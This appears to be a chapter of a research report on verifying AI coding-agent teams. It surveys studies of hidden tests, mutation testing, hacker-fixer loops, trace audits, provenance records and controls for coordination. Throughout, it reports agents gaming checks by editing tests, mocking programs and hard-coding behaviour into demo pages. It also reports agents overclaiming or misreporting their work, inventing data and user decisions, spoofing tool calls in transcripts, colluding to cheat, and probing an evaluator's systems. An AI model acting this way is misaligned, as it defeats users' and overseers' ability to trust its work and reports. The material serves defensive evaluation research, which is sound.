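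Five models each attempted all ten tasks. In 11 of the 50 runs, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, and these 11 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Some drop was to be expected because selecting runs with high visible scores favors lucky ones, but luck doesn't explain most of the drop. When the researchers repeated all ten tasks with more time for each case, the average was 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases, and the hidden score was lower on every task.

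Of 270 recorded runs of the products on hidden cases, 157 (58%) produced no valid result, mostly because the program stopped with an error. Reading the code gave little warning of these failures. A model graded the source code of every product. Excluding products from the weakest coding agent, those that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 for their code, while the rest averaged 45.8.

In five other tasks, coding agents had to improve an existing agent, and the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The versions they chose gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote keyword rules for the kinds of task it had seen, which raised one visible score by 59.4 points and lowered the hidden score by 15.1.

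### Passing 222 tests without a working library

Keeping the test code secret is not enough if agents can run the tests as often as they like. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's coding agent Copilot a working table component for React, a toolkit for building web pages. The agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild it as a reusable library for another toolkit, Angular. The researchers ran 222 tests of how the table should behave on a demonstration page, because a library's behaviour is visible only when a page uses it.

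In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In 12 other runs, the agents could run the tests and see the name of each one that passed or failed, but not its code. Eleven of these runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

An audit of the code found that in seven of the 12 runs, the agent had written sorting, selection or other tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page. The library's version of that behaviour was either unused or missing, so anyone who installed the library would not get the behaviour that the tests had confirmed. One run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

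This is a check gap, and more hidden tests of the same kind would not have closed it, because they would have run on the same page. The instructions asked for reusable parts in every run. In half of the runs with access to the tests, the instructions also described the tests as an aid, not the goal. GPT-5.5 still bypassed the library in two of its three runs with this added instruction, while Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed it only in runs without the added instruction. Three runs for each combination are enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how often.

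### Why hidden tests added little in EvilGenie

One experiment seems to weaken the case for hidden tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming puzzles. They hid 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, and left the rest in a file that the agents could read and edit. They also had language models judge whether the submitted code was cheating. The hidden tests added very little to what the judges found. As a judge, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating on puzzles with sound tests. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed all the hidden tests even though they relied on rules of thumb that did not work in general, and a few honest solutions failed a hidden test.

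The main reason is probably that the researchers chose the hidden tests at random from the original ones, so both sets contained the same kinds of input. If the invoice team had hidden six of its own twenty samples, the faulty parser would have read those correctly too. Hidden tests chosen this way mostly catch programs fitted to particular cases. They caught many in AgentSWE, where coding agents spent a long time raising a visible score, but EvilGenie contained few such programs. People confirmed only 12 cases of cheating in the 308 solutions used to compare the judges. Most of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions also failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden scores could not identify them.

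The judges also had an easier job than they would have had in the other studies, because puzzle solutions are short and a list of memorised answers is easy to spot. SpecBench's programs can run to tens of thousands of lines, and in AgentSWE, grades for the code barely distinguished working products from broken ones. The judges may also have missed more than the figures suggest, because people mainly reviewed solutions that a judge or test had flagged.

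A judge and a hidden test detect different problems. The judge looks for cheating, so it would rightly clear the agent that wrote the invoice parser, which made an honest mistake. The parser would still fail a hidden test that used a real invoice.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

A failed hidden test often doesn't show whether an agent cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by giving agents tests that no correct program could pass. In tasks from two existing collections, they altered a test so that it contradicted the written description, for example by requiring a function to return 5 when the description called for 4. In another version, they kept the original test too, so the program had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

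The agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A pass is therefore enough to show that an agent broke its instructions, without anyone reading its code.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software bugs when one test was altered, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short puzzles with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote functions that changed their answer depending on how many times a test had called them, or that returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

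When the researchers gave GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for a person, its cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. The models date from 2025, and most tests in everyday work don't contradict the task, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in normal use. We also can't tell from them why the agents cheated. An agent might have decided, despite being told otherwise, that the test was a better guide than the description to what the user wanted.

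The company could use the same idea to detect invented data by including in its request an invoice number that the supplier never issued. If the team returns a total for that invoice, it made the total up.

### Trying the check on work of known quality

A hidden test can be as lax as the team's own checks. Before relying on one, a developer can try it on work already known to be good or bad.

An agent that does nothing should score zero, but if the accounts are empty, it will pass a check that every total in them matches its invoice. The rule applies to the task as a whole, not to each test, because regression tests should pass before anyone changes the program.

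A known good solution should pass, and if it doesn't, either the check is wrong or the software around it is broken. In ImpossibleBench, where every solution should fail, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tried an empty answer and the original correct fix on the altered software tasks. They removed the tasks that either answer passed, which were 8.8% of those with one altered test and 3.4% of the contradictory ones.

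Mutation testing tries the check on many slightly faulty programs. Suppose a developer makes ten copies of the invoice parser and changes one detail in each. One copy reads the first number on the page instead of the total, another drops the cents, and so on. One of the changes turns out to have no effect on the result, which leaves nine faulty copies. The mutation score is

faulty copies that the check rejects / all faulty copies

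The results for two of the team's checks, both run on its made-up invoices, might look like this:

| Check | Faulty copies rejected | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| The parser returns a number | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| The parser's totals match the expected ones | 8 of 9 | 89% |

The copy that survives the stricter check might be one that mishandles refunds, which the check misses because no sample has a negative total. The developer can then add such a sample. But the tests could score 100% even though the original parser misreads 1.250,00, because the parser has no code for that format that could be changed. Mutation testing is therefore better at finding gaps in the checks than gaps in the inputs, and the company would still need real invoices.

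Ma and colleagues used a cruder version to confirm their audit of the Angular libraries. They replaced working parts of a library with code that does nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the page was not using the library to resize columns. In a Claude run where the page did use it, 12 of the 29 failed. They did the same to all 12 library parts that the audit had classed as unused, and no test result changed.

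### Agents that attack and repair a check

Small faults are a weak test of a check, because an agent seeking a high score may do things that no programmer would do by mistake. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three leading models to pass the checks for 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models could not read the checks, but they found a way to pass them in 323 tasks (16%). In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. It could instead replace the program that reports the resolutions with a mock, a script that printed the three expected lines.

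The researchers then had agents repair the checks in a loop:

1. A hacker tries to pass the check without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the check to block the trick.
3. A solver does the task honestly. If the changed check rejects its work, the software undoes the change.

The loop stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker failed three times in a row. The hacker was a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, but it could read the check's code, which partly made up for its weakness. The researchers then tested the repaired checks against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench.

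| Attempts that passed the check | Before the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks using published tricks | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The loop blocked many attacks but also made the checks reject more honest work. In one task, a fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which then rejected legitimate solutions that used a different setup of the problem.

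This side effect was worse on KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics chips. The loop cut the success rate of published tricks from 62% to zero, but the final check also rejected every honest attempt. After a further repair relaxed the check, it accepted 92% to 98% of them. The problem arose because the researchers had saved time by using a stored reference solution in place of the solver. That solution never used the standard method for adding custom code, so nothing stopped the fixers from blocking that method. A developer who replays known good solutions should therefore use several that work in different ways.

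### Keeping the check out of the agents' reach

Many of these tricks work because the check runs in the same environment where the agent worked. If a test calls a program that the agent has replaced, or reads an answer file that the agent has edited, it doesn't matter that someone else wrote the test.

The problem extends to well-known benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a later paper from the team, lists 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. The researchers were trying to break the benchmarks, so their results show what an agent could do but not how ordinary agents earn their scores.

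*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to move the check out of the agent's environment. The researchers audited 1,860 tasks and found 409 (22%) with a check that models could cheat. They then put each check in a separate environment, copied in only the agent's output files, and ran an improved version of the repair loop. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

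| What the attacker knew | Original check | Check moved | Check moved and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Published tricks | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| The check's code | 99% | 96% | 63% |

This time, 91% of honest attempts passed, compared with 93% before. The new loop replayed a collection of good solutions after every change and had a solver start the task afresh. Moving the check hardly helped against an attacker that could read it, because it could produce a file with exactly the properties the check tests for. The choice of files to copy also matters. In one software-repair task, the researchers at first copied the agent's whole working folder, so tests the agent had altered could replace the real ones.

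Agents can still have a visible score to work with. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), agents have their own scorer, and an isolated evaluator recomputes the result on data they cannot reach. The invoice team could likewise keep its twenty samples, then give the parser to someone in accounts to run on real invoices.

The separation between the agents and the tests has to include the network. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which five recent models cheated in 8% to 14% of runs. One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alarm, and AISI said it might have succeeded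 against weaker security.

### Where outside tests fall short

Hidden tests become less reliable as people use the results to make choices. If someone picks the best of twenty parsers by its score on the same hidden invoices, luck inflates that score, just as it did when the orchestrator picked one using the samples. Even a pass or fail result reveals some information about the tests, and one agent in the Angular study ran the tests 114 times. A company can reduce the problem by keeping one batch of invoices for a single final test, or by collecting new ones every month.

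Hidden tests also cost money. The SpecBench researchers wrote 2,783 of them and spent about $39,000 in model charges to run their experiments. Most users need far less testing than that.

Both hidden and visible tests can be wrong. Nine of EvilGenie's 154 puzzles had tests that contradicted the description or accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex wrote memorised answers into its code for four of those nine, but for only one of the other 145. The sample is small, but faulty tests that agents can see may well encourage cheating, as well as fail honest work. Hidden tests are also not always independent of the agents they test. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the tasks and hidden cases, competed as one of the coding agents, and graded the new agents. People checked and revised its drafts, but they could have missed a misunderstanding that affected all three of the model's roles.

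Finally, an agent may recognise that it is being tested and be more careful than it is in ordinary work. This matters little for tests of a finished parser, which either reads an invoice correctly or does not, but it matters more for tests of the agent's own behaviour, such as whether it invents data when a server is down.

A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. Developers often use one model to review another's actions and reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*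 (December 2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several properties this review depends on are weakening.

A model that identifies an input as a likely test may behave no differently, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it will do at work. The company could make its own test harder to recognise by putting the invoice number the supplier never issued into an ordinary night's batch.

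## Comparing what the team reports with what it did

Finding the report gap requires comparing the report with the trace, because hidden tests don't measure it. This trace audit also works for jobs that have no tests, such as reviewing a folder of documents.

### Checking a report one claim at a time

An auditor splits the report into separate claims, then searches the trace for the tool call that would support each one. A claim is supported if the trace contains the evidence, contradicted if the trace shows that something else happened, and unsupported if the trace isn't enough to tell whether the claim is true.

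The invoice team's task list showed "collect invoices" as completed, and its orchestrator wrote, "The invoice reader is complete. All 20 tests pass." The company had asked for a program that downloads the supplier's invoices and enters their totals in the accounts, so "complete" implies that the program does at least these two things, as well as passing its tests.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the trace contains | Result |
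|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tests pass | The output of a test run | "20 passed" | Supported |
| The team collected the invoices | A download that returned files | A timeout, then twenty files that the agent wrote | Contradicted |
| The program can download invoices | A run that reached the supplier's server | Runs with a mock server only | Unsupported |
| The program reads the supplier's totals correctly | A comparison with totals from the supplier or from accounts | A comparison with totals that the first agent invented | Unsupported |

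An auditor who checked only the numbers would find nothing wrong, since the team reported 20 passes and the trace shows 20. The full audit would show that no agent had tried a real invoice, though it still would not reveal that the parser misreads 1.250,00.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since the program might connect to the real server once the server is back. A claim can also lose its support. A test run supports "all tests pass" only if no agent changed the program or the tests afterwards, so the auditor has to check whether events happened and in what order.

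### Recording where each file came from

Reading a whole trace is slow, and an agent that receives only a folder of invoices may not have the trace at all. A provenance record, which lists where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, can travel with the files. For the invoice team, it might look like this:

| | A real invoice | One of the team's twenty files |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | The download program | The first agent's file editor |
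| Source | An address on the supplier's server | None |
| Fingerprint | Matches the file that the server sent | Nothing to compare it with |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. With this record, the agent writing the parser could have seen that none of the twenty invoices came from the supplier. A program could also have rejected any test that used an invoice without a source, so the verifier would not have had to judge whether the invoices looked real. The download program has to write the record because an agent that makes up invoices could also make up their sources.

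Scientists have long kept such records for their data. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) cites PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing provenance, and newer systems that apply the idea to agents.

Data can be wrong even when its source is known. The climate-information system that sent latitude and longitude in the wrong order received genuine records from the correct database, and a provenance record would have named that database. If the provenance record had also included the request, a careful reader might have noticed the swapped coordinates.

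### Agents that claimed to have read everything

The researchers who studied upward deception blocked every task on purpose. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead used long tasks that agents could finish, and looked for overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do. An agent can overclaim without meaning to mislead anyone, and even when its finished work is good.

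Their test suite, OverclaimBench, gave agents five jobs: checking the security of a billing service, checking the security of a cloud computing set-up, deciding whether a payments program was ready for release, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. Each job came with 100 to 519 files, in which the researchers had planted one to four serious defects. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

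Twelve models attempted each job 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' coding products, and every set of files was short enough for each of these models to handle at once. The other four, which anyone can download and run, used Claude Code.

A program searched each trace for lines of text that occurred in only one file. It counted a file as touched if a single one of its unique lines appeared in a tool's output. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). For these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final report and the list of missed files, and judged whether the agent had disclosed missing them.

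| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed files but claimed to have read everything | 409 | 58% |
| It missed files and did not disclose this | 213 | 42% |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |

The researchers call the second and third groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and more than half of all runs. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were not significantly more honest about incomplete work.

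In the worst example the researchers describe, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 "in full". Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and 85 of the files never appeared in the agent's conversation. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the largest group it had not read.

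Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The main cause was skipping material, not the false claim itself. Agents reported 83% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their conversation, and only 2% otherwise. The agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where defects were hard to find. But their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

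The overall percentages depend heavily on the choice of jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. An agent can do a sensible review by searching for the important parts, so failing to mention unread files is less serious than claiming to have read them. The researchers had the judge repeat each decision eight times, and it reached the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. The judge was therefore consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

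The results also suggest that training against false claims may not carry over to other kinds of task. OpenAI had reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. One possible reason is that these jobs were tedious rather than impossible, so the agents never reached an obvious failure to admit.

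### When subagents do the reading

Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing the files among several agents meant that more of them were read, using another 1,200 runs with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. The instructions required the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half. The researchers' program combined everything the lead agent and its subagents had read.

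| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Requiring subagents clearly improved the reviews and reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the lead agent disclosed this in only 12 of 195 reports, compared with 66 of 342 when agents worked alone. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete delegated reviews were misleading. The 83% figure is for Claude Opus 5 and is based on only six reviews.

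The increase in misleading reports came from the Claude models, since the GPT models' reports were nearly always misleading in both conditions. Part of the increase may come from a difference in which reviews remained incomplete. An agent that has read half the files has a record of this in its conversation, while an orchestrator with six subagents has mostly their reports. If one subagent skips two files and reports that it finished, the orchestrator may repeat the claim without detecting that it is false.

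Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which says the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". But in one of the researchers' examples, Claude Fable 5 used six subagents to read all 221 files of the payments program, then checked every serious finding against the code before reporting it.

A developer could prevent many of these false claims without relying on the orchestrator's judgement. The software that runs the subagents can list the files each one opened, and a short program can compare the combined list with the folder's contents and add a line such as "46 of 221 files not opened" to the final report.

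### How often this happens in ordinary work

Transluce's study of ordinary coding conversations covered 8,600 sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and from the group's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session using written rules. When Claude rated a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against that rating and then decided whether it should stand.

Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. It defines overselling as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the trace supports. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant, for example because the agent invented evidence. Some agents said that a review had passed before it had finished, or falsely claimed that review agents had approved the work. In one session, an orchestrator noticed that a subagent had failed, did the work itself, and recorded it as a success.

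Another agent invented a user's decisions, which is the same problem as the invented invoices. It was supposed to interview the user about the design of a product, but its tool for asking questions returned sixteen blank replies. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions, in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

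*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. GPT-5.4 was used to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by saying too early that something was finished or working. In a typical case, the agent said that a feature worked and the developer replied that it still failed.

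These percentages measure different things:

| Study | Cases counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews with missed files that the agent did not disclose | 80.4% of incomplete reviews |
| Transluce | Severe overselling, whether or not the user noticed | 1.8% of sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting that a developer objected to | 22.6% of episodes with an objection |

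The 22.6% is a share of episodes, about 3,640 of them, and not of sessions, many of which contain no episodes. If each of these episodes came from a different session, about 18% of sessions would contain one. Since one session can contain several, the true share of sessions with a detected objection of this kind is probably lower. Counting objections, however, misses every false report that the developer believed. Transluce's method can find those, but the 1.8% leaves out all the milder cases. Both studies used SWE-chat, so they are not independent.

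Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes fell, so misreporting did not necessarily become more common. The increase in its share was also not statistically significant when they analyzed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately. Newer models may be more honest about unfinished work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its earlier models to falsely claim it has completed a task.

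### Software that links claims to evidence

LEDGER is a tool that helps a person do a trace audit. It runs alongside an agent and copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results as they happen, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A language model then groups these records into steps and draws links between them, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start with a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the file or command behind it.

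For the invoice team, the links would lead from "complete" to the test run, from the test run to the twenty invoices, and from the invoices to the agent's file editor. No link would lead to a successful download.

In one of LEDGER's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version of the function passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard, and ran another test. The final report mentioned a single passing run, but LEDGER's record showed which part of the work each test had covered.

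Kim and colleagues, who developed LEDGER, have not measured how often its links are right. The copied records come from rule-based software, but the groups and links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong or incomplete. LEDGER therefore lets reviewers open the original record behind each link. The links are best treated as an index to the trace, not as evidence in themselves.

Other tools deliver a verdict without a human reviewer. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that operate websites, called the Universal Verifier. The verifier first writes criteria from the user's request alone, so the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the work. When the screenshots conflict with the agent's claims, it relies on the screenshots.

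The researchers compared it with two older verifiers on 106 attempts that outside annotators had labelled. The last column again shows how confident a reader who starts at 50% should be in the work after the verifier accepts it.

| Verifier | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected | Reader's confidence after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original model | 60% | 12% | 59% |
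| WebJudge, original model | 40% | 12% | 69% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 75% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 73% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 90% |

A newer model improved the older verifiers, but the Universal Verifier's design improved the results further. On another set of 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failures. The researchers had used that set while developing it, so the 8% is a better guide. The verifier agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. When annotators saw its reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always because it pointed out a failure they had missed.

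The 90% applies only if half of the attempts succeed. The published accuracy figures imply that about 17 of the 106 attempts did, and at that rate a little over 60% of the attempts the verifier accepted had actually succeeded. With so few successes, the share of them that the verifier wrongly rejected is also a rough estimate.

The Universal Verifier also gives separate scores for how well the agent worked and whether the user got the result. An agent blocked by a login page can score well for its work even though the task failed. The invoice team's first agent could also have scored well for its work by reporting the timeout. A developer who used both scores in training could therefore treat an honest failure differently from a careless one.

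Sometimes the trace doesn't contain enough information, so a verifier has to inspect the finished product. For example, a trace may show that an agent saved a spreadsheet, but not whether its formulas still work when someone changes a number. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a verifier called Gandalf that opens the files itself and can run code on them. They tested it on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks, each of which two bankers had judged separately.

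Gandalf achieved an F1 score of 0.864 out of 1 at finding unmet criteria. F1 combines the share of unmet criteria it found with how often it was right when it reported one. The best older verifier scored 0.852 but cost five times as much to run. Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished and works on a copy of the files from a separate user account. This prevents it from repairing the work it is judging, which some of TeamBench's verifiers tried to do.

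### Errors and forgeries in the record

A complete trace can show that an agent opened a file, but not that it understood the contents. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report 17% of the defects whose relevant lines had all appeared in their conversation. The researchers also gave a model a single flawed proof and asked for the usual approval. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly, without noting the change, and approved the proof. It also said it had checked the argument line by line and that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. The trace would show only that the model had opened the file. An auditor would also have to look at the proof to see that the claim was false, but could notice the missing justification without doing any mathematics.

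Model judges also make mistakes when they read traces. In the study by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 agreed with human experts on the type of problem 84% of the time, but on the severity of the damage only 64% of the time. The experts, working separately, agreed with each other on severity in 71% of cases. Transluce found omissions particularly hard to catch, because a judge has to search the entire trace to confirm that something never happened. The model that audited AI-written research wrongly flagged many sound projects, even when it had the logs and code.

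More seriously, agents can falsify the trace. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together on ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they got their answers, so they looked for ways to change what it would see.

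Some agents managed to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of such spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, according to Smyth and colleagues. All the spoofing METR saw was small in scale. The transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board, so the 7% doesn't measure how often agents do this in ordinary work. METR may also have missed some spoofing. The transcripts were so long that its investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

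An audit is trustworthy only if its records come from a recorder that the agents cannot edit. The recorder has to sit outside the agents' environment and observe what actually happens, such as which programs run, which files change and which servers reply. Copying the transcript to a safe place is not enough, because the copy would contain the same false command. For the invoice team, the simplest outside record may be the log of the supplier's server, which would show whether anyone had downloaded an invoice that night.

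## Telling real coordination from a better score

Hidden tests can show that a team's work is good, and a trace audit can show that the team reported it honestly. Neither shows that the agents coordinated, meaning that they adjusted their work to one another in a way that changed the result. This matters to users because teams usually cost more than single agents, and because "three agents checked this" is reassuring only if each agent contributed something. A rising score is weak evidence of coordination because a team can raise its score in several other ways.

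### Other explanations for a better score

Suppose one agent writes a correct invoice parser 40% of the time. If five agents work without communicating and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that at least one parser is correct is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. If tests on real invoices then identify the correct parser, the group improves on the single agent by 52 percentage points without any coordination, and one agent making five independent attempts would do just as well.

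Teams also tend to use more computation, as Anthropic's research system did. Sometimes one strong member would have done as well alone. The team's verifier may be more lenient than the single agent's, which raises the score without improving the work. Instructions can also affect the score. In TeamBench, one model gained as much from a shorter brief as from a team.

### Four controls

Researchers can test these explanations by running altered versions of the team on the same jobs and scoring them all with the same held-out test. The results below are invented, with the full team of five reading 85% of real invoices correctly and one agent in an ordinary run reading 50%.

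| Control | Invoices read correctly | Result that would suggest coordination |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the team's whole budget | 70% | The full team does better |
| Five agents working alone, with the best parser chosen at the end | 76% | The full team does better |
| The team with one member replaced by a newcomer | 79% | The score falls, although the newcomer is equally capable |
| The team with its messages withheld or shuffled | 75% | The score falls in both cases |

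The team scores 35 points higher than an ordinary run. A bigger budget accounts for 20 of those points and separate attempts for six, so the remaining nine may come from coordination. The budget has to include tool calls and chances to run tests as well as tokens. Each version also needs many runs, because each run produces only one parser, and a lucky result could easily account for nine points.

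The second control depends on who chooses the best parser. If the researchers choose it using the hidden invoices, the five independent agents get help that the team did not have. A fairer comparison chooses the parser using only the information the team had, such as its own samples. The researchers' choice is still useful as an upper limit, because a team that beats it has outperformed each of the five agents working alone.

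Removing a member is harder to interpret. If only one agent has the password to the supplier's server, removing it stops all the work, but that shows only that the others lacked the password. It is more informative to replace the member with an agent that has the same model, tools and role but none of the earlier messages. If the team does equally well, the original member's exchanges with the others did not matter much. If the researchers remove a member without replacing it, they should give its budget to the rest of the team.

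Researchers can shuffle messages by replacing them with ones the same team of agents wrote for a different job. This keeps the length and style but makes the content irrelevant. Wrong messages can do harm, so a lower score after shuffling doesn't prove that the original messages helped. It is better evidence if the score also falls when the messages are withheld, although the useful part may have been as simple as the location of a file.

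### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools and instructions the same. Single agents and teams had the same average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

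In one kind of team, the agents worked independently, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In another, an orchestrator handed out the work and reviewed the results. The other two kinds let agents discuss the task, one with an orchestrator and one without. The table shows average success rates, some calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and subagents |
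|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software faults | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

In financial analysis, the orchestrated team scored 28 points higher than the single agent, an improvement of about 80%. Independent agents achieved about 20 of those points without exchanging a message. One agent could study regulatory filings while another looked at the news, and much of the benefit apparently came from this parallel work. The remaining eight points are a better estimate of what the orchestrator added, though they could partly reflect its choice among answers, because the independent teams had no agent to choose among theirs.

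On five of the six tasks, the orchestrated team did better than the independent agents, but it clearly beat the single agent only on financial analysis. Communication can therefore improve a team's results even when a single agent would have done better. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, using a team changed performance by −0.3%, but the effect varied greatly between tasks.

The Minecraft task shows how a team can do worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three steps. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team's messages used up tokens that a single agent could have spent on planning.

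Kim and colleagues also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would do better or worse than a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. But the statistical term behind the threshold was no longer significant once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

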